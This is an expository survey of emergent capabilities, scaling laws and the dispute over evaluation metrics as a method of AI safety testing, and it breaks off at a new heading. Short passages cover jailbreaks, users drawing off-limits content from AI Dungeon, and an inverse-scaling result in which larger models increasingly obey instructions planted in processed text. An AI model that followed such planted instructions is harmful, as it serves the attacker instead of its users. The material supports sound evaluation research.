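# Evaluating emergent capabilities and scaling behaviour as a method of AI safety research

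## What emergence and scaling mean, and why safety researchers test for them

An emergent capability is an ability that larger AI models have and smaller ones lack, and that extrapolation from the smaller ones did not predict. Scaling behaviour is how a model's performance changes as its developer trains it with more computation, parameters or data. AI safety researchers study the two together by testing models of different sizes, testing a single model at several stages of its training, and comparing each release with the one before it. They use the results to try to forecast what the next model will be able to do, because some abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, are dangerous, and a developer who learns of one late has little time to prepare.

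### How developers make and test a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions to trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The parameters start out random. In pretraining, the developer runs the network on a very large corpus and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out in an explainer on emergence that programmers specify only this learning procedure. The finished model can state that apples grow on trees, for example, although nobody programmed that fact into it.

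Pretraining produces a base model. Post-training then shapes it through fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards some outputs over others. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes abilities as latent in the base model and the later techniques as ways to elicit them, though he acknowledges in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post of November 2026, that this is a simplification. Elicitation in this sense means anything that brings out what a model can do, including prompting, tools, fine-tuning and extra computation.

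A downstream task is one that people care about for its own sake, such as solving an equation or writing a program, unlike predicting text. An evaluation is a planned test, with a stated scoring method, of what a model can do or tends to do.

### Loss, and the formula that relates it to scale

Developers track pretraining by the model's loss on held-out text, meaning text that they kept out of the training corpus. For a held-out text of T tokens,

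L = −(1/T) · Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. Perplexity is exp(L). Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, their average is 1.15, and the perplexity is about 3.2. On average the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among roughly three equally likely tokens. Lower is better, but no model will reach zero, because text is not fully predictable. Pachocki concedes that nobody knows where the floor lies, and also that developers measure loss on different datasets, which makes their figures hard to compare.

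Scale is the size of a training effort, and a scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss (or some other score) to it. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this curve to the final losses:

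L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that the researchers estimate from the data. The constant e (not the base of natural logarithms here) is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have on this kind of text. The term a/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and b/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The exponents α and β set how quickly those two terms shrink. With α at 0.35, for instance, each doubling of N cuts the parameter term by about 22%. The predicted loss therefore falls smoothly and flattens as N and D grow, but the formula has no term for performance on any downstream task.

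Training takes roughly C ≈ 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade parameters against data. Minimising L under that constraint gives the condition α·a/N^α = β·b/D^β, from which Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in about equal proportion. They checked this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same budget as the earlier Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of downstream tasks. The word "larger" is therefore ambiguous, since Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but used the same compute and more data. It has become more ambiguous since then because developers now train some small models on far more data than the loss-optimal ratio to make them cheap to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

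The form of the law has held up better than the published constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit and found that the original estimates did not match the data, partly because the fitting procedure had stopped too early and partly because of rounding. Their own fit agreed with the two other methods in the original paper, so the advice on proportions still stands. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports a more serious problem for forecasters. It fitted the formula to only the smaller training runs and then predicted the larger ones, with a fifty-fold gap in computation between the largest run in each group. The formula describes the whole dataset well, but its predictions got worse as the gap widened, so even loss, the predictable part of the subject, can be forecast only over a limited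 range of computation.

### Four senses of "emergent"

Much of the argument about emergence comes from people using the word for different things.

In its broadest sense, "emergent" means "not designed in". CSET observes that everything a neural network can do is emergent in this sense, since developers design only the structure and the learning procedure. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, defends a philosophical version of this view. Each artificial neuron does a simple weighted sum, which we understand completely, yet the ability to recognise a cat belongs to the network as a whole, and nobody can in practice derive it from the neurons one by one. Havlík may well be right, but this broad sense is not much help to someone planning a test, because it also covers abilities that everybody expected.

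The narrower usage comes from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a survey of tasks on which only large models did well. They call an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". CSET notes that the paper also relies on two ideas that this definition leaves out. The first is that the ability appears suddenly, with scores near chance up to some scale and well above chance beyond it. The second is that nobody could have predicted the ability from the smaller models.

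Unpredictability does not follow from Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence, though they treat it as if it does. An ability can be absent in a small model and present in a large one but have risen gradually in between, along a curve that anyone could have extended. It can also rise sharply at a point that someone predicted from a finer measurement. An ability can even surprise researchers without any change of scale. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did much better on some problems when the prompt led it to write out intermediate steps, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting.

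The survey itself contains evidence that an ability can be emergent in one sense and not in another. On six of the tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already falling among small models whose scores were still close to chance, so the same ability looked gradual on one measure and sudden on another. On 14 other tasks, the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored near chance, while a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, trained with less computation than either, did better than chance. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and a different architecture as possible reasons. Whatever the reason, the size at which an ability appears depends on the series of models and how its developer trained them, so it may differ in the next series.

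From here on, an "emergent capability" is one that is absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and not predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Whether it appears suddenly is a separate question.

### The safety argument

The case for testing took shape in two papers. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, February 2022) argued that models like GPT-3 combine a predictable overall loss with unpredictable specific abilities. Its clearest example was three-digit addition. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion model 8%, and the 175-billion model 80%. The paper compared this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than any single day. A model can become competent at addition with no visible change in its loss curve, because loss is averaged over all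 tokens. If one token in a 10,000-token text is the answer to a sum, and its probability rises from 0.01 to 0.9, the average loss falls by only 0.00045.

Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at the AI developer Anthropic, wrote mainly about policy. The following year, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed a testing procedure to address the same worry. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes. By "extreme" they meant harm on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. They wanted developers to test whether a model is capable of causing such harm and whether it is inclined to do so. Before a large training run, the developer would test earlier and smaller models and use the results to forecast how the planned model would perform. During the run, it would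 repeat the tests at regular intervals, and if the results were bad enough it would delay, pause or train a weaker model. Testing would continue before and after release.

Put as premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. Developers discover what a model can do after they have trained it, or partway through.
2. A fall in loss does not tell them which abilities will arrive.
3. A dangerous ability could arrive between one test and the next.
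4. Neither theory nor inspection of a model's internals can yet replace testing.
5. Developers must therefore measure abilities repeatedly, and try to forecast them.

Developers discover a model's abilities rather than install them, which follows fairly directly from how pretraining works. They can still anticipate some abilities. A developer who rewards a model for solving programming problems expects it to get better at programming, and is usually right, but doesn't know how much better it will get or what else it will learn. The premise that developers discover abilities would weaken if they began to publish, before training, long lists of abilities with expected levels, and later tests confirmed those predictions.

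Ganguli and colleagues say that lower loss goes with better performance on many tasks on average, so a falling loss is good evidence that a model will improve at something but poor evidence about which tasks it will improve at. Pachocki writes of OpenAI's past models that it was not clear in advance that particular abilities would appear at particular levels of loss. His statement carries more weight because he is proposing loss as an industry-wide measure of progress. Ability can also rise while loss stays the same. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied in December 2026 that reinforcement learning has this effect, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. His examples included OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same pretraining loss but very different scores on an index of ability. The best evidence on the premise that loss does not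 predict specific abilities comes from registered forecasts, which researchers record before anyone has tested the model. If forecasters working from loss can say which named tasks the next model will manage, the premise is wrong.

A dangerous ability could emerge between tests if it improves quickly relative to how often developers test for it. GPT-3's developers trained no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so most of the improvement in addition appeared between those two sizes. But the developers chose that gap, and testing models of intermediate sizes might have shown steady improvement. Addition is also harmless. Finding out whether tests could miss a dangerous ability would require closely spaced tests on tasks such as hacking, with a record of how long the ability took to go from its first signs to a level that matters for safety.

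On theory and inspection, Havlík's argument supports the premise but is not enough to establish it. He holds that a network's complexity makes it practically impossible to predict when an ability will appear, while CSET says that emergence makes such prediction difficult, not impossible. The word "yet" limits the premise to the present. A theory that named an ability and the scale at which it would appear, before anyone had seen it, would count against the premise. So would a method of reading a model's internals that reliably found abilities which behavioural tests had missed. Shevlane and colleagues wanted such inspection to supplement behavioural tests eventually, and did not suggest that it could replace them.

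The conclusion is that researchers should both measure and forecast abilities, but the premises do not support both equally. Repeated measurement makes sense if abilities appear without warning, while forecasting makes sense only if there is some warning. Shevlane and colleagues ran into this problem. They recommend predicting a large model's abilities from smaller ones, but a few pages later they list emergence among the limitations of their approach, because some abilities appear only at greater scale and make that analysis much harder. The method works only if there are abilities that simple extrapolation misses but better forecasting catches. How many dangerous abilities are of that kind is an empirical question.

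### What nobody thought to test for

A standing objection to this testing is that it finds only what someone thought to test for. An evaluation scores performance on a set of tasks, so an ability that none of the tasks calls on doesn't affect the score. Ganguli and colleagues wrote in 2022 that whole areas of competence may stay unknown until someone happens to supply the input that draws them out. Their example was AI Dungeon, a fantasy game whose makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for role-play. Players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss anything. Pachocki expects OpenAI's next reductions in loss to bring new abilities and says "we may not be testing for them today".

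Even on a task that testers did choose, a model's failure is weaker evidence than a success, because a different prompt might have worked. CSET gives the example of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer has tried to prevent. An automated search might find a jailbreak that a human tester could not.

Shevlane and colleagues accept most of this. They list unknown routes to harm among the limitations of evaluation, and warn that people may trust a clean result too much and release a risky model because of it. They recommend testing models broadly before release, including deliberately trying to make them misbehave, then monitoring them afterwards and designing new evaluations based on what the monitoring finds. This should shorten the time an ability goes unnoticed, but some abilities will be discovered only after the public has the model, which may be too late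 if the ability is dangerous.

How much the objection matters in practice depends on how many important abilities people have found in released models that no earlier test had covered. Researchers could count these. Chain-of-thought reasoning in GPT-3 is one example. If a careful search found few others, and none of them dangerous, testers could reasonably worry less about abilities they had failed to imagine.

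## Comparing models of different sizes, and the dispute over metrics

Much of the evidence for emergent abilities comes from experiments from 2020 to 2022, in which researchers gave the same tasks to models of several sizes and looked for the size at which scores began to rise. Newer models do far better on many of those tasks, but the experiments remain relevant because researchers still use their design, and because a dispute over scoring that intensified in 2023 affects how well tests of small models can warn of abilities in larger ones.

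### How researchers run a comparison

Researchers start with a fixed set of questions and a family of models, which are models of different sizes that one developer built in much the same way. They put the questions to every model in the same format. In the early studies this was usually a few-shot prompt, which contains a few solved examples followed by the question. The model continues this text, and its parameters do not change. Researchers compare free-text answers with a reference answer. For multiple-choice questions, they usually compute the probability that the model gives to each option and take the most probable one as its answer.

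Researchers then plot each model's score against the computation used to train it, on a logarithmic axis. They estimate this computation as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The largest GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so C is about 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. The plot also needs to show the score expected from guessing, which is 25% for a question with four options and close to zero for an arithmetic problem where the model must write the answer. An ability that appears suddenly shows up as a flat stretch at this level followed by a steep rise.

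### Where scores left chance

Many of the examples come from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks that Srivastava and colleagues published in 2022. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) report in their survey of the debate, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, that the BIG-bench team rated tasks for linearity (how steadily the score rises with scale) and breakthroughness (how far it jumps at a particular scale). The team also noticed, before the later dispute over metrics, that the jumps disappeared under metrics that give partial credit.

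Wei and colleagues combined BIG-bench results with published scores on other tests. The table lists some of their examples, with the smallest model in each family that scored clearly above chance. OpenAI made GPT-3, DeepMind made Gopher, and Google made PaLM.

| Task | Family | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
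| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common misconceptions | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, telling apart the senses of a word | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The thresholds vary by model family. On BIG-bench's arithmetic problems, GPT-3 rose above chance at about 2 × 10²² operations, while Google's LaMDA needed about 10²³, five times as many.

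GPT-3 scored at chance on the Word in Context benchmark at every size. Its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM, which kept the same basic design as GPT-3, later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters. The case shows the risk of explaining a flat result too quickly, because researchers could learn very little about larger models from chance-level scores at the sizes tested so far.

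Some techniques also helped only above a certain scale. Chain-of-thought prompting beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more. Fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but helped at around 100 billion. Training a model to write out its working helped with 8-digit addition at a much smaller size, from 40 million parameters upwards.

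Wei and colleagues also examined whether some kinds of task are more likely to improve suddenly. Two of them sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. More than 50 improved smoothly, 25 rose abruptly above chance with GPT-3 or LaMDA, others did so only with PaLM, and dozens stayed at chance in every model. About 40 fitted none of these categories, often because they had too few questions. Tasks labelled analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation and truthfulness had the highest proportions of sudden gains. Arithmetic and mathematics had fairly low proportions, although the best-known examples of sudden gains came from arithmetic. The type of task was therefore of little help in forecasting sudden gains.

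The sorting also depends on judgement. Wei and colleagues list "periodic elements", a task about the chemical elements, among those that improved smoothly, while Berti and colleagues give it as an example of a breakthrough. If researchers disagree about the shape of past curves, they will struggle to agree on whether anyone predicted the next one.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Scores can also fall as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find examples, and reported the results in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). They suspected that training a model to predict human text might teach it bad habits, since a good predictor has to reproduce people's mistakes and stock phrases. Of the 99 submissions, 11 won prizes. The organisers tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind,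 trained with between 10¹⁸ and 10²³ operations. Some of these models were private, so entrants could not have tuned their tasks to them. Human checkers agreed with the official answers on at least 98% of the questions they sampled from each winning task.

McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes for larger models doing worse on some tasks. One is that memorised text overrides an instruction. When asked for a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", larger models were more likely to choose "fonder". Another is that models imitate human errors. In a task on the logical rule modus tollens (if P implies Q and Q is false, then P is false), small models were right nearly every time and large ones almost never. The correct answer to every question was "yes", so a model that always favoured one answer would get all of them right or all of them wrong, which makes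 the result look more dramatic than it is.

A third cause is an easy task that resembles the real one. Models were asked what a beagle is *not* a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. Small models guessed, but larger ones chose "dog", apparently because they recognised that a beagle is a dog and missed the "not". Finally, correct examples in a prompt can suggest the wrong rule. In one task, models were given examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost, then asked about a bad bet that happened to win. Larger models tended to approve of it.

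Some of these trends reversed in larger models. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, which came out before the contest organisers' full paper, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the same 11 tasks on PaLM, whose largest version took about five times as much computation to train as any model in the contest. Scores declined steadily on only four tasks. On six, they fell and then rose again, and on one they rose throughout. Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that small models score near chance because they can do neither the real task nor the easier one that resembles it, medium-sized models score worse because they do the easier task, and large models can do the real one. This explanation fits the beagle example well, but they did not test it experimentally.

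The recovery was often partial. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on three of the six tasks, including the beagle questions and the altered quotations, the largest PaLM still did worse than the smallest. The comparison also included only four PaLM models, so each U-shaped curve is based on four points. Recovery was inconsistent in GPT-4 too. On the betting task, accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again in GPT-3.5, then reached 100% in GPT-4, so extending the earlier trend would have given the wrong prediction. But on the altered quotations, GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model.

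For safety, the more worrying reversal is when performance improves with scale and then declines. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in text that a model is only supposed to process, such as a command hidden in a sentence it has to capitalise. Models got better at ignoring such commands up to about 10²¹ training operations and worse after that. McKenzie and colleagues think that very small models could not do the capitalising, while larger ones followed instructions well enough to follow the planted ones too. They scored this task by loss, so part of the decline may be growing confidence in wrong answers. Even so, a developer who had tested only the small models would have seen steady improvement and expected it to continue.

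The trends also depended on the prompt. When Wei, Kim and colleagues added a single solved example, all four of the remaining declines in PaLM became U-shaped or flat. With an example that included step-by-step reasoning, PaLM models of every size were almost perfect on modus tollens. The earlier result was therefore specific to those models with that prompt. The contest's organisers awarded none of the larger prizes, because no entry showed convincingly that its failure would have serious consequences in the real world. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) extends the idea to newer kinds of model, describing tasks on which they do worse when they spend more computation on working out an answer.

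### How a metric can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the models behind many published jumps had been improving steadily, and that the jumps came from the way researchers scored them. Their derivation starts with a simple scaling law for the loss per token of a model with N parameters:

loss = (N/c)^α

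where c is a positive constant and α is negative, so that loss falls as N grows. They use this form only as an illustration, and any smooth decline would do. Since the loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability p that the model gave it, the probability of producing the right token is

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

which rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that a correct answer is L tokens long and that the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right, known as exact match, and the expected number of wrong tokens are

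exact match = p^L

expected errors = L(1 − p)

The expected number of errors is close to what researchers call token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. For an answer of ten tokens the two scores behave very differently:

| Probability that each token is right | Exact match | Expected errors out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
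| 0.8 | 10.7% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 59.9% | 0.5 |

Between the first two rows, errors per answer fall by three and exact match rises by about 11 percentage points. Between the last two, errors fall by only one and a half, but exact match rises by 49 points. Someone who saw only the exact-match column might think the ability appeared at the end, although most of the reduction in errors came earlier. The effect grows with the length of the answer. A model with p = 0.8 gets 80% of one-token answers right, 51% of three-token answers and 11% of ten-token answers.

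Small tests can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly. A model whose true exact-match rate is 0.1% will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten, so it will look as if it cannot do the task at all. Schaeffer and colleagues add that if developers train few large models, the plot will have few points in the region where the score rises.

Multiple-choice scoring can have a similar effect, even though the answer may be only one token long. Suppose a question has two options and successive models give the right one a probability of 0.30, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.55. The usual score is 0, 0, 0 and 1, because only the last model prefers the right option. The Brier score, here the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right option, improves at every step, from 0.49 to 0.36, 0.30 and 0.20.

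### The tests of the metric argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the argument on the four GPT-3 models then available to outside users, which had 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They asked for products of two-digit numbers and sums of four-digit numbers, and scored the outputs in two ways. As model size increased, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped, while token edit distance improved smoothly. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy also fell with answer length at roughly the rate that p^L predicts. Because both metrics scored the same outputs, the difference in the shape of the curves can only have come from the scoring. This is the strongest part of their evidence, though it covers only two arithmetic tasks and four models.

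For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues could work only with published results. Of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed any sign of emergence. In Jason Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities, over 92% of the BIG-bench cases used either exact match or the usual multiple-choice score. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-bench results use those two metrics, since common metrics will appear often in any list. As a more direct test, Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA had jumped under multiple-choice scoring and rescored its outputs with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. Berti and colleagues count only three such tasks and say that one of them had not really shown a jump under the original scoring.

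Berti and colleagues also object to how Schaeffer and colleagues identified jumps in the first analysis. The measure, which comes from BIG-bench, divides the gap between the best and worst scores by a typical step between neighbouring models (the square root of the median squared step). For four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the gap is 85 points and the typical step is 10, which gives 8.5. Most people would call that a jump, but according to Berti and colleagues the cut-off was 100. They are right that this is very strict. However, Wei's list did not use the measure and pointed to only four metrics, so the objection is weaker than it first appears.

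In the last test, Schaeffer and colleagues did the reverse and created jumps on purpose. Researchers had not reported sudden gains in image models, so they applied harsher metrics to several kinds of image network whose performance improved smoothly. One set of networks compresses and reconstructs photographs, and its average error falls gradually with size. When they instead measured the share of images with an error below a fixed cut-off, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. The same happened with networks that classify handwritten characters when they gave credit only for classifying several in a row correctly. These results show that a metric can create a jump, but not that a metric created any particular jump in a language model.

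Schaeffer and colleagues also raise a statistical worry. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, and with so many combinations some will look like jumps by chance. (They put the number of combinations at around a million, but their own figures multiply to 88,000.)

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" states that language models may have emergent abilities, and that its claim concerns only some of the reported ones. Some of the publicity went further, including an article by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that reported the work under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". The experiments do not support any such prediction.

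### Replies to the metric argument

One reply is that some answers are useful only when they are entirely right. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487, which equals 9724. An answer of 2724 has a token edit distance of only one from the correct answer but is off by 7,000. Wei and colleagues had earlier made a similar point about unscrambling words, for which they thought exact match was the only sensible metric. Dangerous tasks can also require every part to be right. A long attack on a computer network, like the one the UK AI Security Institute simulates in its tests, may do its worst harm only if the attacker completes every step.

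I think this reply is correct, but it does not refute Schaeffer and colleagues, who accept that the best metric depends on what people want. A model's error rate can fall gradually even though the model becomes useful (or dangerous) rather suddenly. A safety tester has reason to record both error rate and exact match, since the error rate may give early warning and exact match is closer to the harm.

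Berti and colleagues make a related complaint about the arithmetic results. Even with more test questions, accuracy on the longer answers rose from under 10% in the smaller models to nearly 100% in the largest, and Schaeffer and colleagues plotted it on a logarithmic axis, which makes the rise look gentler. This is a fair criticism of Schaeffer and colleagues' claim that the abilities "evaporate". It is a weaker objection to their argument, which predicts this sort of steep rise in accuracy and offers an explanation for it.

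Another reply is that some jumps remain under finer metrics. Wei and colleagues tried several partial-credit metrics on three tasks that call for written answers, and scores jumped on every metric. These included BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how much of the wording matches a reference text. But these metrics are not smooth either. BLEU multiplies together the match rates for sequences of one, two, three and four words, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that both BLEU and a version of ROUGE change sharply when the error rate per token changes slightly. A jump in BLEU is therefore weak evidence that the model itself changed suddenly.

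Probabilities provide better evidence. The gradual fall in loss that Wei and colleagues found among small models fits the metric argument, but on three written-answer tasks the loss curve also bent at about the scale where accuracy rose sharply. Berti and colleagues describe two later experiments with similar results. Du and colleagues tested models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, plotted their scores against loss instead of size, and still found jumps when they used the Brier score. Gu and colleagues trained models on a mixture of web text and invented biographies, and found sharp changes in how much the models learned even when they measured loss directly. If these results hold up, changing the metric will remove only some of the jumps.

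It is also much easier to find a smooth curve afterwards than to forecast with one. Wei and colleagues said their own loss curves did not let anyone predict the scale at which an ability would appear. Forecasting exact match with the formula above requires the value of p for a model that nobody has trained yet. It also requires knowing how the errors are distributed, because real errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. Exact match can be as high as p if all the errors fall in the same few answers, and as low as 1 − L(1 − p), or zero where that is negative, if they are spread out as much as possible. For ten-token answers with p at 0.95, the range is 50% to 95%. With p at 0.8, it is zero to 80%, which is too wide to be much use as a forecast. The formula gives a single figure of 10.7% in that case only because it assumes the errors are independent.

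Their advice to use continuous metrics for forecasting is still sensible. But a researcher who tries several metrics and keeps the one that gives a smooth curve has already seen the results, so only a forecast registered in advance would really test the metric.

### The dispute since 2023

Newer work makes it harder to classify jumps in ability as simply real or false. In an experiment described in a survey by Berti and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on counting and addition. Models of the same size differed only in the random numbers that training started from. Near the size where the ability appeared, the results fell into two groups, models that had learned the task and models that had not. As size increased, the proportion of successful models rose smoothly.

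Published comparisons generally have one model at each size. If the outcome at a given size is partly luck, the same family could have shown a sudden jump or a gradual rise, depending on which group each model fell into. Zhao and colleagues found similar grouping in 80 repeated runs of larger language models on MMLU questions, and it persisted when they used a continuous score. They reset and retrained parts of existing models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well the result applies to a frontier model trained from scratch.

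According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang pooled results from a public leaderboard covering 1,186 models on six tests and 4,569 models on six harder ones. They found no sharp transition on any of the twelve tests. Scores rose gradually and then levelled off, at around 7 billion parameters for the easier tests and 84 billion for the harder ones. This is good evidence that the average score across many models changes gradually with size. It is weaker evidence about any single model family, because if each family jumps at a different size, the average of all of them will still be smooth. The results are therefore less useful to a developer about to train one particular model.

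Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell hold that emergence, as physicists understand it, requires a new and simpler internal mechanism that explains the behaviour, and that the shape of a performance curve, sharp or smooth, cannot show whether one exists. Berti and colleagues largely agree, and note that researchers have not checked most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list for such a mechanism. Havlík likewise argues that disputes about metrics overlook the nature of emergence. Knowing how an ability forms inside a network might help testers predict it, but for now they have to work mostly from behaviour.

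### Are these abilities only in-context learning?

In a separate objection in 2023, Lu and colleagues argued that many emergent abilities are really one ability, in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. They tested four families of models (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks, and separated the effect of examples in the prompt from the effect of fine-tuning on instructions. Without examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing, except on a test of knowledge about Hindu mythology, which mainly requires memory, and a test of grammar with made-up words. Lu and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning on instructions improves performance but does not give models a real ability to reason. I rely here on the account by Berti and colleagues.

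If this is right, the long list of sudden abilities should be shorter. When a model gets better at learning from examples, its scores improve on many tasks at once because researchers tested all of them with examples. Forecasting would also be simpler, since forecasters could track one underlying ability instead of dozens.

Berti and colleagues reply that newer models have made the finding less relevant, citing scores such as 87.7% for OpenAI's o3 on a set of graduate-level science questions. High scores show that the 2023 results are a poor guide to what models can do now, but they do not show what produces the ability, because none came from repeating Lu and colleagues' experiment with and without examples.

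The explanation matters less for safety than it might seem, because someone who wants a model's help with an attack can put examples in the prompt and use an ability that appears only with examples. But the objection does change how testers should work. A test without examples may miss an ability, and a set of tests that all use examples may be measuring the same thing repeatedly.

### What comparisons across sizes cannot show

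The gap between GPT-3's two largest models makes its jump in addition hard to interpret, and such gaps were not unusual. The table lists five of the model families that Wei and colleagues used. The last column shows how many times as much computation went into each family's largest model as into its second-largest.

| Family | Sizes listed | Range of parameters | Training tokens | Gap at the top |
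|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 8 | 125 million to 175 billion | 300 billion for each | 14-fold |
| LaMDA | 13 | 2.1 million to 137 billion | 132 to 674 billion | 5-fold |
| Gopher | 4 | 417 million to 280 billion | 300 to 325 billion | 43-fold |
| Chinchilla | 4 | 417 million to 70 billion | 199 billion to 1.34 trillion | 66-fold |
| PaLM | 3 | 8 to 540 billion | 780 billion for each | 9-fold |

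Gopher's MMLU score rose from about chance with 7.1 billion parameters to well above it with 280 billion, but the model family has no sizes in between, so rescoring the results can't show whether the rise was sudden. Training more sizes would help, but this is most expensive for large models, where the question matters most.

The models also differ in more than size. Chinchilla's largest version was trained on nearly seven times as many tokens as its second-largest. The differences are greater across families, which is why McKenzie and colleagues warn that comparing families by training computation can mislead. In one of their tasks, models received a list of easy algebra problems, nearly all with the same answer, and then had to solve one more. Larger models did worse in the GPT-3, Gopher and Anthropic families and better in PaLM, so even the direction of the trend depended on the family.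 Wei and colleagues found that, to answer questions in Persian, a model needed both PaLM's training data and at least 62 billion parameters. A plot of score against size alone would make the whole improvement look like an effect of scale.

Using the same prompt for every model may favour the large ones, because a small model may be unable to use the examples or the request for step-by-step reasoning even if it has some of the underlying ability. In the PaLM experiments, the smallest model often did worse when it had to reason in steps, and Wei, Kim and colleagues attributed this to its limited capacity for that kind of reasoning. A single prompt may also understate the ability of large models, since their scores can vary more with the format of the prompt, as Perez and colleagues found in 2021.

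Later work sometimes showed that smaller models could have abilities thought to require large ones. Fine-tuning on instructions first seemed to need about 68 billion parameters, but Sanh and colleagues then got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. Human raters preferred OpenAI's InstructGPT, which had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on human feedback, to much larger models. The thresholds in the 2022 survey are best read as the sizes of the smallest models that had succeeded by then with the methods people had tried.

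The choice of questions can also change the shape of a scaling curve. TruthfulQA selected questions that were hard for GPT-3, and unsurprisingly GPT-3 scored at chance at every size. Gopher, which was not used in the selection, scored more than 20 points above chance at its largest size. Tests of dangerous abilities can be distorted in the same way when their designers keep only the problems that current models fail.

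## Controlled training experiments and theories of sudden learning

When ability jumps from one model to the next in a published family, the models usually differ in more than size, often in their data or length of training. Researchers can remove much of this ambiguity by comparing models that share a corpus and a training recipe and differ in only one respect, such as the number of parameters, the length of training or the random seed (which sets the model's starting parameters and often the order of its data). They can also test checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. A long run can supply dozens of checkpoints, which fill the gaps that published model families leave between sizes.

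### Ability plotted against loss

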